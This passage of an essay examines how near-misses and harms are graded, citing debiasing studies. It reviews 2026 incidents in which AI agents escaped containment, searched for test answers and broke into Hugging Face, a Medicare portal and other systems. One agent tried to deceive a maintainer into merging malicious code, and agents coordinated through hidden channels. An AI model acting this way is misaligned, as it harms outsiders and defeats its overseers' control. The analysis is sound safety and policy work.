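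Researchers could test for this with Baron and Hershey's method. They would give the grader the same log with a harmful ending, a harmless ending or no ending, and ask separately how much damage occurred and how well the agent behaved. Only the damage rating should depend on the ending. Unlike the students in 1988, the grader could make each judgment in a fresh session, with no earlier answer to repeat. The version without an ending would show which way the grader errs, as it did with the Dutch physicians.

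### The case for thresholds based on harm

Legislators still have good reasons to require reports only after harm. One is that people can verify harm more easily than they can agree on what might have happened. Two of Jiao's colleagues independently coded 150 of the incidents involving children. Their agreement on the worst-case flag was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each flagged about half of the incidents, they would have disagreed on roughly one in five. A company facing a fine could fairly object to a rule that two trained coders apply so differently.

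Agreement on the type of harm was better, at 0.73 on a similar measure, but below the 0.80 researchers conventionally want for firm conclusions. Verifying harm is therefore easier than imagining it, but can still be difficult. Gomez and colleagues found that psychological distress and loss of dignity fit poorly into existing severity scales, even when regulators clearly considered the harm serious.

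Another reason is the burden of reporting. Suppose a company's agents do a million jobs a month, breach their limits in one job in 1,000, and cause serious harm in one in 1,000 of those breaches. The company would file one report a month if it had to report only serious harm, and 1,000 if it had to report every breach. If each report takes two hours to investigate, reporting every breach would require about 12 full-time investigators. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, and a regulator who receives 1,000 reports may overlook the one that matters.

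Thresholds based on harm also protect companies from speculation about worst cases and let them know in advance what the law requires. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but they exclude almost every incident. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's approach for financial firms, whose criteria include an outage of more than 24 hours, more than 100,000 affected clients or a loss of more than €100,000. These harms are modest and easy to measure. PocketOS's 30-hour outage would have exceeded the 24-hour limit whether or not the company recovered its records.

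The argument from verification is weaker than it seems when the harm happens somewhere else. The executive writing for TechRadar lists several long delays in 2026, including the 72 days it took to detect a false tip that an Anthropic model had sent to the police. He notes that companies often keep logs for only 90 days. If nobody has to preserve evidence until harm is confirmed, the records that would explain it may be gone by then.

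Some harmless events are as easy to verify as an injury. Investigators can check whether a model's weights left the company, or whether an agent connected to a system outside its limits, without imagining what disaster might have followed. The need for verifiable rules is therefore a reason to base them on observable events, whether or not those events caused harm.

A regulator can handle the volume of breaches without a full report on each one. Gomez and colleagues suggest that for continuing harms, companies should monitor the usual rate and report abnormal changes. Companies could do the same for harmless breaches. The company with a million jobs a month would write one detailed report about the failure that did serious harm, and give the regulator only a count of the other 999. If that count rose to 2,000 without an increase in the number of jobs, the regulator could ask why before anyone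 was hurt.

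## How were the AI agent incidents of 2026 judged?

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute discovered that agents they had been testing or training had acted against outsiders without being told to. In one of the four best-documented cases, the agents did no known harm. The other three were break-ins, which had already harmed someone before anyone judged them. Each break-in could have ended much worse, and in that sense all four cases contain a near-miss.

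### An attack that failed

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the case with no known harm. AISI tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July it ran a computer-security challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious incident, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

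The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI says its investigators have found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported more firmly that the incident "caused no actual harm".

### Three break-ins

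The largest breach was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The agents got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and searched for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

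Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was more critical and reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings.

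OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. In the first incident, agents took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further in. In the third, a research model compromised a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that two such disclosures in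 nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

The fourth case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body and then broke into a Medicare statistics portal. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message the next day.

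Australian officials differed in tone about the hack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it as minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Jo Briskey, who chairs a parliamentary committee on AI, called it "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The table compares the four cases. Its entries for credible harm are judgements about what could have happened, and the investigators did not grade them.

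| | AISI's tests | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known harm** | None found | Stolen credentials, internal data and private code | Three organisations breached, with stolen credentials and access to live data | Access to non-public statistics and internal files |
| **Credible harm** | Malicious code in software that other people run | Tampering with code or models that users rely on | Harmful software on many more machines | Altered or deleted files, and perhaps access to more sensitive data |
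| **What stopped it** | A maintainer outside the test, then AISI's monitoring | Hugging Face's security response (a barrier) | First: nothing known. Second: automatic removal of the software (a barrier). Third: the model stopped itself | Nothing known |
| **Time unnoticed** | Up to three days | About two days at Hugging Face, and nine before OpenAI made the connection | About three months for the earliest | Up to 54 days at OpenAI, and 84 at Services Australia |
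| **How the developer or tester described it** | A "serious incident" to interpret "with caution and nuance" | Misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | A response that was "not good enough" |
| **How others described it** | No actual harm (The Decoder) | No malicious intent (Hugging Face's chief executive); missed warnings (Axios) | A real risk, but no proven pattern (Lowenstein Sandler) | "Minor" (the prime minister); "utterly unacceptable" (the committee chair) |

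Some of these descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Albanese could call the hack minor because the agent took little of value, while Briskey could object that OpenAI's agent broke in at all and that the company took months to say so. Albanese was judging how severe the hack actually was, and Briskey was judging conduct. Hugging Face's belief that OpenAI meant no harm is about intent. One of its employees is quoted in Fortune (2026) as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but an agent that is only looking for test answers can still give away a company's passwords.

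### Saying that nobody was hurt

Statements of "no harm" in these reports are usually findings that readers need. AISI reported that it had found no harm and still called the incident serious. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had "found no evidence" that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The agency needed to know this to decide what to do first. These statements would show outcome bias only if somebody used the harmless result as a reason to think better of the decisions behind it.

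The wording does matter, however, because "We found no evidence of harm" depends on how good the records are and how hard somebody looked. News reports tend to drop that qualification, as The Decoder did with AISI's statement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the agent accessed no personal health records or sensitive data. Readers who see only the shorter version will be more confident that no harm occurred than the investigators were.

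Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian committee that the breach was "not super sophisticated". That is hardly reassuring about the risk, because if an agent needed little skill to get in, other agents could probably do the same.

### What the endings depended on

Hugging Face's security response is the clearest example of a barrier in the four cases, but Hugging Face was the victim, and OpenAI's own barriers had already failed. OpenAI's staff traced the breach because agents had also attacked the company's internal systems, in separate actions that played no part in the break-in. The attacks set off an alarm on 19 July, and staff found Hugging Face credentials the next day while investigating. Without those attacks, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what the agents had done elsewhere.

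Services Australia did not know about the Medicare portal incident for 84 days, so it could not have stepped in to limit the damage. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have found out without OpenAI's email. Either the server's contents or the agent's task must therefore have limited the damage, and it is unclear from the published accounts which. If the server held only statistics and had no connection to patient records, its design would protect patients next time too. If the agent could have reached those records but did not need them, patients were lucky that its task was about spending.

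Anthropic's three incidents ended differently. In the first, agents recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but none stopped for that reason. In another, Mythos 5 published software on a public registry, which automatically removed it after roughly an hour, too late for 15 systems. In the remaining incident, a research model stopped by itself, which is what Anthropic most wants to see. Anthropic's newer model behaved better than the two older ones, but Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison and adds that even this model went further than it should have.

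Ranked from most to least serious by known harm, Hugging Face's case would come first and AISI's last. Ranked by how long the people running the agents took to notice, AISI's would still come last, at three days at most, but Hugging Face's would drop to third. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach and nearly eight weeks to record the one at Medicare, while Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident. An organisation that notices nothing for three months cannot intervene during that time, even if its agents happen to do little damage.

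### The case for a lenient reading

All of these agents ran without the usual safeguards. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access open because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It says the public does not get the models under these conditions, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three incidents.

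OpenAI supports the same argument with an experiment. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks systems it should leave alone. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. It also found that an automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI produced these results itself and calls some of them preliminary, but they are direct evidence about *p*, the chance that an agent begins a course of action that could lead to an accident.

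The tasks were unusual too. The test OpenAI was running had 898 problems, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that the agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. AISI reports that faulty instructions sometimes led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. But it does not think this fully explains their behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

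These incidents are therefore limited evidence about whether a company's customer-service agent will attack a stranger. The reading is much less persuasive as an account of how safely the developers worked. A tester who switches off a model's safeguards needs the remaining barriers to be stronger. At AISI the path to the internet was open by choice, at Anthropic it was open by mistake, and at OpenAI the agents forced it open. In each case outsiders who had never agreed to take part bore the risk, and it made no difference to them whether the agent was a product.

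The Medicare breach also fits the lenient reading poorly, because the agent was researching public spending, not taking a hacking test. One of the first warning signs at OpenAI, in May, likewise came from an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open some files it needed. Missing files and difficult requests are common in office work, although agents that do such work for customers have more safeguards.

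OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face breach as an outlier has also become harder to accept without qualification. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. It had searched records of billions of runs, so even several hundred such incidents would be extremely rare per run. But a company that runs billions of agents can still have one-in-ten-million events regularly.

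Pinsent Masons, a law firm, mentions the more cynical view that the companies disclosed these incidents as a publicity stunt for their new tools. A desire for publicity may well have influenced how they told the story. But Hugging Face had reported a crime before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so OpenAI cannot have invented the breach.

### What the maintainer's refusal shows

On the harsher reading, AISI's agents did no known harm because of people and conditions that nobody had arranged. AISI itself says that the margin "was narrow" in several cases and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The maintainer's refusal is the best example, although whether it counts as a planned safeguard depends on whose safety is in question. It does for the open-source project, whose review of proposed changes worked as designed, but for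 AISI the maintainer was a stranger who had no part in the test and did not know that AISI was relying on anyone. AISI had not chosen the project, and the next agent might pick one with a busier or more trusting maintainer.

The *p* times *q* model shows how much a reviewer could learn from the refusal. Suppose an evaluator had estimated before the tests that 1% of runs would produce an attack on an outsider (*p*) and that half of such attacks would do serious harm (*q*), which gives a risk of 0.50% per run. Suppose also that the evaluator held both estimates as loosely as the company held its first guesses in the database example. Ten bad runs in 122 raise *p* to 5.0%. The refusal counts as one attack that did no harm, which lowers *q* to 33%, but the risk per run still more than triples, to about 1.7%.

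The ten runs do not count as ten successes for the same barrier, because they ended harmlessly for different reasons and some tested no barrier at all. The maintainer did not face ten separate attacks. A member of the public opened some suspicious code only inside an isolated environment, and AISI's own staff ended the runs that were still going. If the evaluator nevertheless treated all ten runs as attacks that something had stopped, *q* would fall to 8.3% and the risk to 0.41%, slightly below its starting value.

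The count used to estimate *p* has a similar weakness. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort, and some agents found accounts and instructions that an earlier agent left for them. An evaluator who counted everything as a single attack in 122 runs would put *p* at 0.90% and the risk at 0.30%. That is too lenient, because an agent that recruits later agents is more concerning, but it shows why 10 in 122 is not a reliable rate.

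The average over seven models also hides how much the models differed. GPT-5.6 Sol produced two of the actions, both in one of its 35 runs, so Mythos 5 must have produced the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The remaining five models produced none in a combined 44 runs. For another run of Mythos 5 in the same conditions, 21% is therefore a better first guess than 5%. Even with the optimistic figure of 8.3% for *q*, the risk would be about 1.7%.

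AISI's figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. AISI's rate of ten in 122 is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or one in about 23,500. But AISI counted attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. AISI had also opened the internet to every agent, whereas Anthropic's total covers runs in which a model could have obtained access. Anthropic's report does not give the number of runs with an open connection that the model noticed, so the six could be a large share of the runs in which an agent had the opportunity.

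The refusal is weak evidence about *q*. It had a 90% chance of happening if maintainers would refuse nine such attempts in ten, and a 50% chance if they would refuse only half, so it was less than twice as likely on the reassuring assumption. An agent can also try repeatedly. If it approaches ten projects and each maintainer refuses nine times in ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one accepts the code. The next attempt could be harder to spot if the agent is more capable, or easier if maintainers have read about this one and become more suspicious.

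### Warnings in hindsight

OpenAI's chronology includes several near-misses. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a service that was supposed to give them only software packages, and an internal team had noticed some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, who were using the same service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop, and two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

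OpenAI acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hindsight bias makes such signals look clearer than they were, so they don't by themselves show that the advice was careless. To judge the people on call fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many similar alarms they received and what they knew about the events in May. Their decision may still have been poor, since they knew that agents were using the network in ways nobody intended, and stopping a test does little harm compared with a break-in. But that argument has to rest on what they knew at the time, not on what happened at Hugging Face.

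The company is harder to excuse than the staff on call. One team knew that agents had got out in May and another knew about the messages in June, but even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the messages' significance. A decision-maker's private information can make an outcome relevant to a verdict, but here that information was spread across several people who had not combined it. A reviewer can excuse each of them for what they didn't know and still fault the organisation for not connecting the warnings.

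By 5 July OpenAI had much stronger evidence. The agents' activity had crashed the service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, removed the credentials the agents had shared and blocked the known gaps. Tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet by another route. Repairing one barrier had lowered *q* for that route, but the agents were still just as likely to look for a way out. On 25 July, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model.

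An alarm that disrupted nothing led to no pause, a crash led to a two-day pause, and harm to another company led to a shutdown. Outcome bias could produce this sequence, but so could sensible updating, because OpenAI learned more at each step about what the agents could do. The published chronology is not enough to distinguish these explanations. A reviewer could get closer to an answer by asking the same staff, before the outcome of a future alarm is known, what evidence would make them stop the test.

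AISI's account shows a less obvious version of the same problem. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The uneventful tests were fair evidence about the older models but much weaker evidence about Mythos 5, for the same reason that small foam strikes on the shuttle were a poor guide to the effects of a large one.

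### What people did next

AISI acted even though its agents had done no known harm, so its response doesn't fit the simple view that complacent organisations act only after somebody gets hurt. It stopped all related tests within an hour, cut internal access to its most capable models and declared a security incident. It then promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and an audit of past tests for similar behaviour.

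Anthropic also acted before it knew of any harm. On 23 July, the first day of its review, it found records suggesting that models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests that day. It identified the three break-ins the next day. According to the machine-written summary of an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the company later temporarily halted some training and reorganised its safety work.

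Neither example shows that a harmless event is enough by itself to make people take a danger seriously. Anthropic was responding to harm at another company, much as airlines learn from one another's accidents. AISI found its rogue agents a week after OpenAI's announcement, when any tester would have been alert to the possibility. An agent that tries to deceive a real person is also unusually vivid, and people take near-misses more seriously when the danger is obvious. When the 27 June alarm came, no recent incident had put people on alert, and the danger was less obvious.

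Another reason not to generalise from these cases is that organisations that dismiss a harmless event rarely publish a report about it. The public knows about the June alarm only because a disaster followed and OpenAI searched its records. The public would not learn of similar alarms at other companies if no disaster followed, so the four published cases cannot show how often people ignore such alarms.

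After a slow start, institutions also reacted to the Medicare breach far more strongly than its known harm would suggest. Services Australia at first handled OpenAI's email as a routine tip, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had made a similar mistake. Kwon told the committee that his colleagues had thought of the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company would now notify victims before it had all the facts, and that it had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

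In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. OpenAI's agent had apparently broken no existing law, but the government plans to create a regulator that can impose penalties and to legislate in 2027, and it is considering criminal penalties for the worst failures. Danger was probably not its only motive, since Australians cherish Medicare and OpenAI's delay had angered ministers. The strength of the response is therefore poor evidence of how close the portal came to a worse outcome.

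The planned duty to report could determine whether Australia hears about the next harmless case. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* quotes Albanese as saying it will cover "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents", where misaligned behaviour means actions an AI system's users did not intend. HeadTopics instead describes a duty to report breaches and other harms. If an agent tried and failed to get malicious code past an Australian maintainer, the first version would clearly cover the attempt, but a company could argue that the second did not. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, as US pilots already can, so they have a reason to report an attempt that nobody else noticed.

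## What reduces these biases when a near-miss is graded?

Reviewers who grade a near-miss usually know that nobody was hurt. Researchers have tried several ways to keep that knowledge from distorting people's judgment. Most of their experiments compared a bad result with an ordinary good one, so we have to extrapolate somewhat to apply the findings to near-misses. Reviewers also have to grade both the decision and the danger, and a remedy that helps with one may not help with the other.

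### Hiding the ending

An outcome can't sway a reviewer who doesn't know it. Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019), in *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians’ assessment of care quality*, asked 93 clinicians to score the care in three written cases from 1 to 5, as if for a hospital review meeting. For each case, they randomly told each clinician either that the patient had recovered fully or that the patient had died shortly after leaving hospital. They found that in some cases doctors were markedly more critical of identical care when the patient died. They also warn that reviewers may miss the lessons of an error if the patient survived, which is the main worry with near-misses.

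In the database story, the reviewer could read the records only up to the manager's approval of the job, including what she knew about the odds and the missing backup, and grade her decision before reading further. But if the company reviews only jobs that went wrong, he will guess that this one did too. Including some uneventful jobs would make guessing harder and also show how often managers make the same decision without anyone questioning it.

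Hiding the outcome from reviewers is less useful when they are grading the danger. To estimate the risk of the next job, they need to know what prevented permanent harm in this one, and that is part of the outcome.

### Rating before the ending is known

A milder version of the same idea is to ask for an opinion before revealing what happened. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tested this and other remedies in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood, so she spends money on the workers' kitchens instead of temporary barriers. The river stays low in one ending, while in the other it floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

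With no remedy, people who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely, and that the farmer was more negligent and more to blame, than people who did not. The effect (Cohen's *d*) was 0.70 for blame and 0.61 for negligence. Other participants estimated the chance of a flood before they learned the ending, and then answered all the questions. In this group the effects were 0.56 for blame and 0.46 for negligence, but the reductions were small enough to be due to chance. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those from another story, about a man who speeds through a junction, early estimates still had no clear effect on blame or negligence.

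This result is disappointing, but participants estimated only the probability in advance and could change their minds afterwards. A company could have the reviewer grade the whole decision before learning the outcome, and treat that grade as final unless the reviewer gives a good reason to change it. A good reason would be that the outcome revealed something the manager had known and the reviewer hadn't, but the fact that the records were back by lunch would not be enough.

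### Thinking about both endings

Kneer and Skoczeń had more success when people considered both endings, one with a flood and one without. Some participants read about two farmers who made the same choice and differed only in whether the river flooded. Others read about one farmer and two possible endings, and learned which had happened. Another group read only one ending but also learned that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table shows how strongly the ending affected people's judgments of the farmer.

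| What participants were given | Effect on blame (*d*) | Effect on punishment (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| One ending, after estimating the chance of a flood | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Two farmers with different endings | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| One farmer and two possible endings | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending and an expert's estimate | 0.38 | 0.63 |

In the comparison group for the experiment with two possible endings, the effects were 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment, so mentioning the other ending roughly halved the effect on blame and cut the effect on punishment by almost two-thirds. Kneer and Skoczeń don't count all of the effect on punishment as bias, because about half of the people who compared the two farmers still chose different punishments for them. On every other question, more than 60% gave both farmers the same rating.

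The expert's figure worked best against hindsight bias. With it, there was no significant difference in how likely people thought the flood had been or how negligent they thought the farmer was. But more than half of them still put the chance of a flood above the 5% they had just read. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts need to choose experts carefully because their estimates are so influential. In an incident review, the figure should come from records made before the event if possible, since an expert who knows about the deletion may also have hindsight bias.

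These effect sizes measure only the difference between people's judgments after a good ending and after a bad one. A remedy could reduce that difference by making people judge less harshly after a disaster, but a near-miss review may need them to judge more harshly after an escape. The farmer's good ending also wasn't a near-miss, because the river never rose.

Comparing cases can also backfire. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, asked people to evaluate someone whose fair intentions led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both. People who saw both gave more weight to outcomes than people who saw one, although the researchers had expected the comparison to draw attention to intentions. In another experiment, people recommending how to divide funds between investment managers showed the same pattern. Emphasising intentions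 before revealing the outcomes helped people who saw both cases overcome the bias. Francesca Gino is also an author of this paper, but her three co-authors state on Many Co-Authors that she was not involved in collecting the data for any of its five experiments.

The two sets of results are compatible. Kneer and Skoczeń's farmers differed only in their luck, so anyone comparing them could see that luck was the only possible reason to rate them differently. Sezer's pairs differed in both intentions and results, and the results may have been easier to compare. A reviewer should therefore compare an incident with a version of the same incident that ended differently. Comparing it with another company's incident is riskier, because the two will differ in many ways and the amount of damage may be the most obvious difference.

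### Warning the reviewer

*Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (Clarkson, Emby and Watt, 2002) tested instructions meant to reduce outcome bias in people evaluating an auditor's judgment that they knew had turned out badly. Jurors face this task when an auditor has approved a company's accounts and missed a fraud. A plain warning about outcome information was only weakly effective. Instructions worked significantly better if they stressed that letting the outcome count is an error of reasoning, or that the evaluation was a serious matter. The improvement from stressing seriousness suggests that some of the bias comes from a lack of effort.

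They also write that attempts to find effective remedies had been "largely unsuccessful", a line Conklin (2022) quotes in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*. Kneer and Skoczeń cite one such failure, a 1996 study by Pohl and Hell in which explaining hindsight bias to participants did not reduce it.

Giving instructions about hindsight before the evidence may help. JD Supra's *Pre-Instruct Your Jurors on Hindsight* describes a study in which some people first read an instruction to view the facts as someone who did not know the outcome. They gave significantly lower estimates of how likely the behaviour had been to cause injury. Lower estimates are the right correction in a trial about an injury, but after a near-miss, a general instruction to be less alarmed by outcomes could make a reviewer even more relaxed. The instruction should therefore warn that a harmless ending can mislead too.

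### Will anyone report it?

None of these remedies helps if the reviewer never hears about the event. Jung, Edmondson and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of psychological safety, the shared belief that people can speak up without being punished or humiliated. They surveyed 78 staff in a hospital department that treats cancer with radiation. The staff read five scenarios: ordinary care, three near-misses, and an error that harmed the patient. In the first near-miss harm could have happened, in the second someone caught the error by luck, and in the third harm almost happened. The staff called each event a success or a failure and rated their willingness to report it from 1 to 7.

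Greater psychological safety was associated with greater willingness to report the event that caused harm (odds ratio 1.96), the lucky catch (1.60) and the event that almost caused harm (1.60). An odds ratio of 1.60 would raise a 50% chance of giving a particular answer to about 62%. Psychological safety had no significant association with willingness to report ordinary care or the near-miss that merely could have caused harm. One explanation is that people risk little embarrassment by reporting something that never came close to hurting anyone.

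The data don't justify calling the effect on events that nearly happened "huge", as the researchers do in *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them*, a blog post about the study. The margin of error for the effect's odds ratio runs from 1.07 to 2.37, so the 50% chance could have risen to anything from 52% to 70%. The study also took place in a single department and measured what people said they would do.

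Staff were more willing to report a near-miss if they saw it as a failure. Yet the researchers told the blog that leaders who describe near-misses as "failures and screw-ups" will hear about fewer of them, because people expect to get in trouble for being associated with a failure. A manager can avoid this conflict by treating the event as a failure of the system and the report as good work. In the database story, she could thank the engineer for mentioning the forgotten copy and make clear that the company had no working safeguard.

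Evidence from other workplaces is mixed. Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues, in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, examined anomaly reports from uncrewed NASA missions. People reported more near-misses when the organisation emphasised safety more and when a project had more at stake. In follow-up laboratory experiments, both factors made people more likely to distinguish a near-miss from a success. But among the Chinese operating-room nurses in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, the link between safety climate and reporting disappeared or reversed once the researchers allowed for closely related factors, such as how easily people could speak up. The researchers attribute the reversal to overlap between these measures and don't conclude that a good climate discourages reports.

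*Psychological safety and patient safety*, a review, found a significant relationship between the two in only five of nine studies. According to the review, all five need qualification, and a department may have few reports because it is performing well or because its staff are afraid to speak.

People can report an event without learning from it. Morris and Moore (2000), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, analysed reports that experienced pilots had filed after dangerous incidents. Pilots were more likely to draw lessons if they had thought about how they could have improved the outcome, as in "if only I had checked the altitude". In the laboratory, college students flew a simulator under different conditions of accountability. Being accountable to superiors in an organisation made them less likely to learn from a near accident, possibly because it gave them a reason not to dwell on their own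 mistakes.

The pilots' reports show only that such thoughts and lessons were correlated, and more conscientious pilots may have had more of both. The simulator experiments are better evidence about accountability, although students in a simulator had no career to protect. Together, the two studies are a good reason to keep near-miss records separate from performance reviews. Neither study examined companies' accountability to regulators, so they don't show that companies should be exempt from it.

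The pilots Morris and Moore studied learned by imagining how events could have gone better. To judge how serious a near-miss was, a reviewer has to imagine how it could have gone worse. An incident form should include both questions, since a pilot who knows only that the plane might have crashed still doesn't know what to do differently.

### Grading what could have happened

Potential-severity grading requires reviewers to imagine how an event could have ended worse. This stops them from grading it as minor just because nobody was hurt, and Kneer and Skoczeń's results suggest that considering another ending can reduce bias. People also need a standard like this for judging severity. A nurse interviewed for *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* said that there were no clear criteria for telling a big mistake from a small one.

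But imagined harm can also distort a grade, for example when vivid details make the harm seem worse. A reviewer who pictures customers shouting and staff losing their jobs may give the deletion a higher grade than one who reads "loss of records", though both have the same event in mind. Kneer and Skoczeń avoided this problem by writing both endings themselves. They thought it best to control the severity of the alternative, which participants in an earlier experiment had imagined for themselves.

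Reviewers also disagree about what is credible, as the two coders who classified AI incidents involving children did. If a company reports only the average of two grades, readers can't tell whether both reviewers thought the event moderately serious or one thought it trivial and the other catastrophic.

A third problem is that the grade can keep rising, because somebody can always add another step. Losing the records would have cost $500,000, but the company might then have failed, its bank might have got into trouble, and so on, until the deletion of one database looks like a threat to the economy. It is better to write the probability beside each further harm. Extra steps then add little to the grade unless they are reasonably likely or extremely costly, and other people can challenge the figures. Stopping at the first harm that would probably have followed can leave out too much. If losing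 the records would have given the company a one-in-20 chance of a $20 million collapse, that possibility adds $1 million to the expected loss, twice the value of the records.

Even a perfect grade of potential severity doesn't measure how good the barriers are. If a tested backup saves the records, the harm without it would still have been $500,000, the same as in the version with the forgotten copy. A company that ranked events by this grade alone would give both the same priority, although only the second needs a backup.

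### A record with separate entries

Several of these problems arise because one number has to describe both what happened and what could have happened. A reviewer could instead fill in five separate entries. This proposal is based on the evidence above but has not been tested.

- **Actual harm** is the damage that people have found so far, including the cost of recovery.
- **Credible harm** is what would have followed without whatever stopped the event. Less certain consequences go here too, each with its probability.
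- **What stopped it** names the barrier, person or lucky circumstance.
- **Would it work again?** gives the chance that the same thing would stop the next such event, with the evidence for that figure.
- **Confidence** states how sure the reviewers are of the credible harm and of that chance, and where they disagree.

The table shows the record applied to three versions of the database story. In the third version, the company has the nightly backup described earlier, which failed in one of 100 tests.

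| Entry | No backup, records lost | No backup, forgotten copy | Tested backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual harm** | $500,000 and months of work | A morning's work | A morning's work |
| **Credible harm** | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **What stopped it** | Nothing | A copy that an engineer forgot to delete | The nightly backup |
| **Would it work again?** | There is nothing to rely on | Only if somebody happens to leave another copy | Yes, about 99 times in 100 |
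| **Confidence** | High, because the loss occurred | High about the missing backup, slightly lower about the cost | High, because staff have tested the backup |

Reviewers should record the same credible harm whether the company loses its records or finds the forgotten copy. If they write a smaller figure because the records came back, the outcome has biased their estimate. The actual harm and the explanation of what stopped it must differ between the two cases. The answer about next time is worded differently but leads to the same repair.

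The tested backup changes what stopped the event and whether that would work again. The credible harm is the same in all three events, and the actual harm is the same with the tested backup as with the forgotten copy. Another wrong deletion has an expected loss of $5,000 (1% of $500,000) with the backup, and the full $500,000 without a backup or a stray copy. Ranking the events by actual harm would put the forgotten copy at the bottom with the tested backup, and ranking them by potential severity would make all three equal. With the separate entries, a manager can see that the forgotten copy needs the same urgent repair as the lost records.

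She shouldn't then average the entries. If she scored actual and credible harm from 1 to 5 each, the lost records would average 5 and the forgotten copy about 3, so the grade would again depend partly on the lucky outcome.

The record doesn't include a judgment of the manager's decision, which a reviewer should make beforehand without knowing the outcome. It also covers only one event, so the company still needs to count all wrong deletions, including any reversed from a backup.

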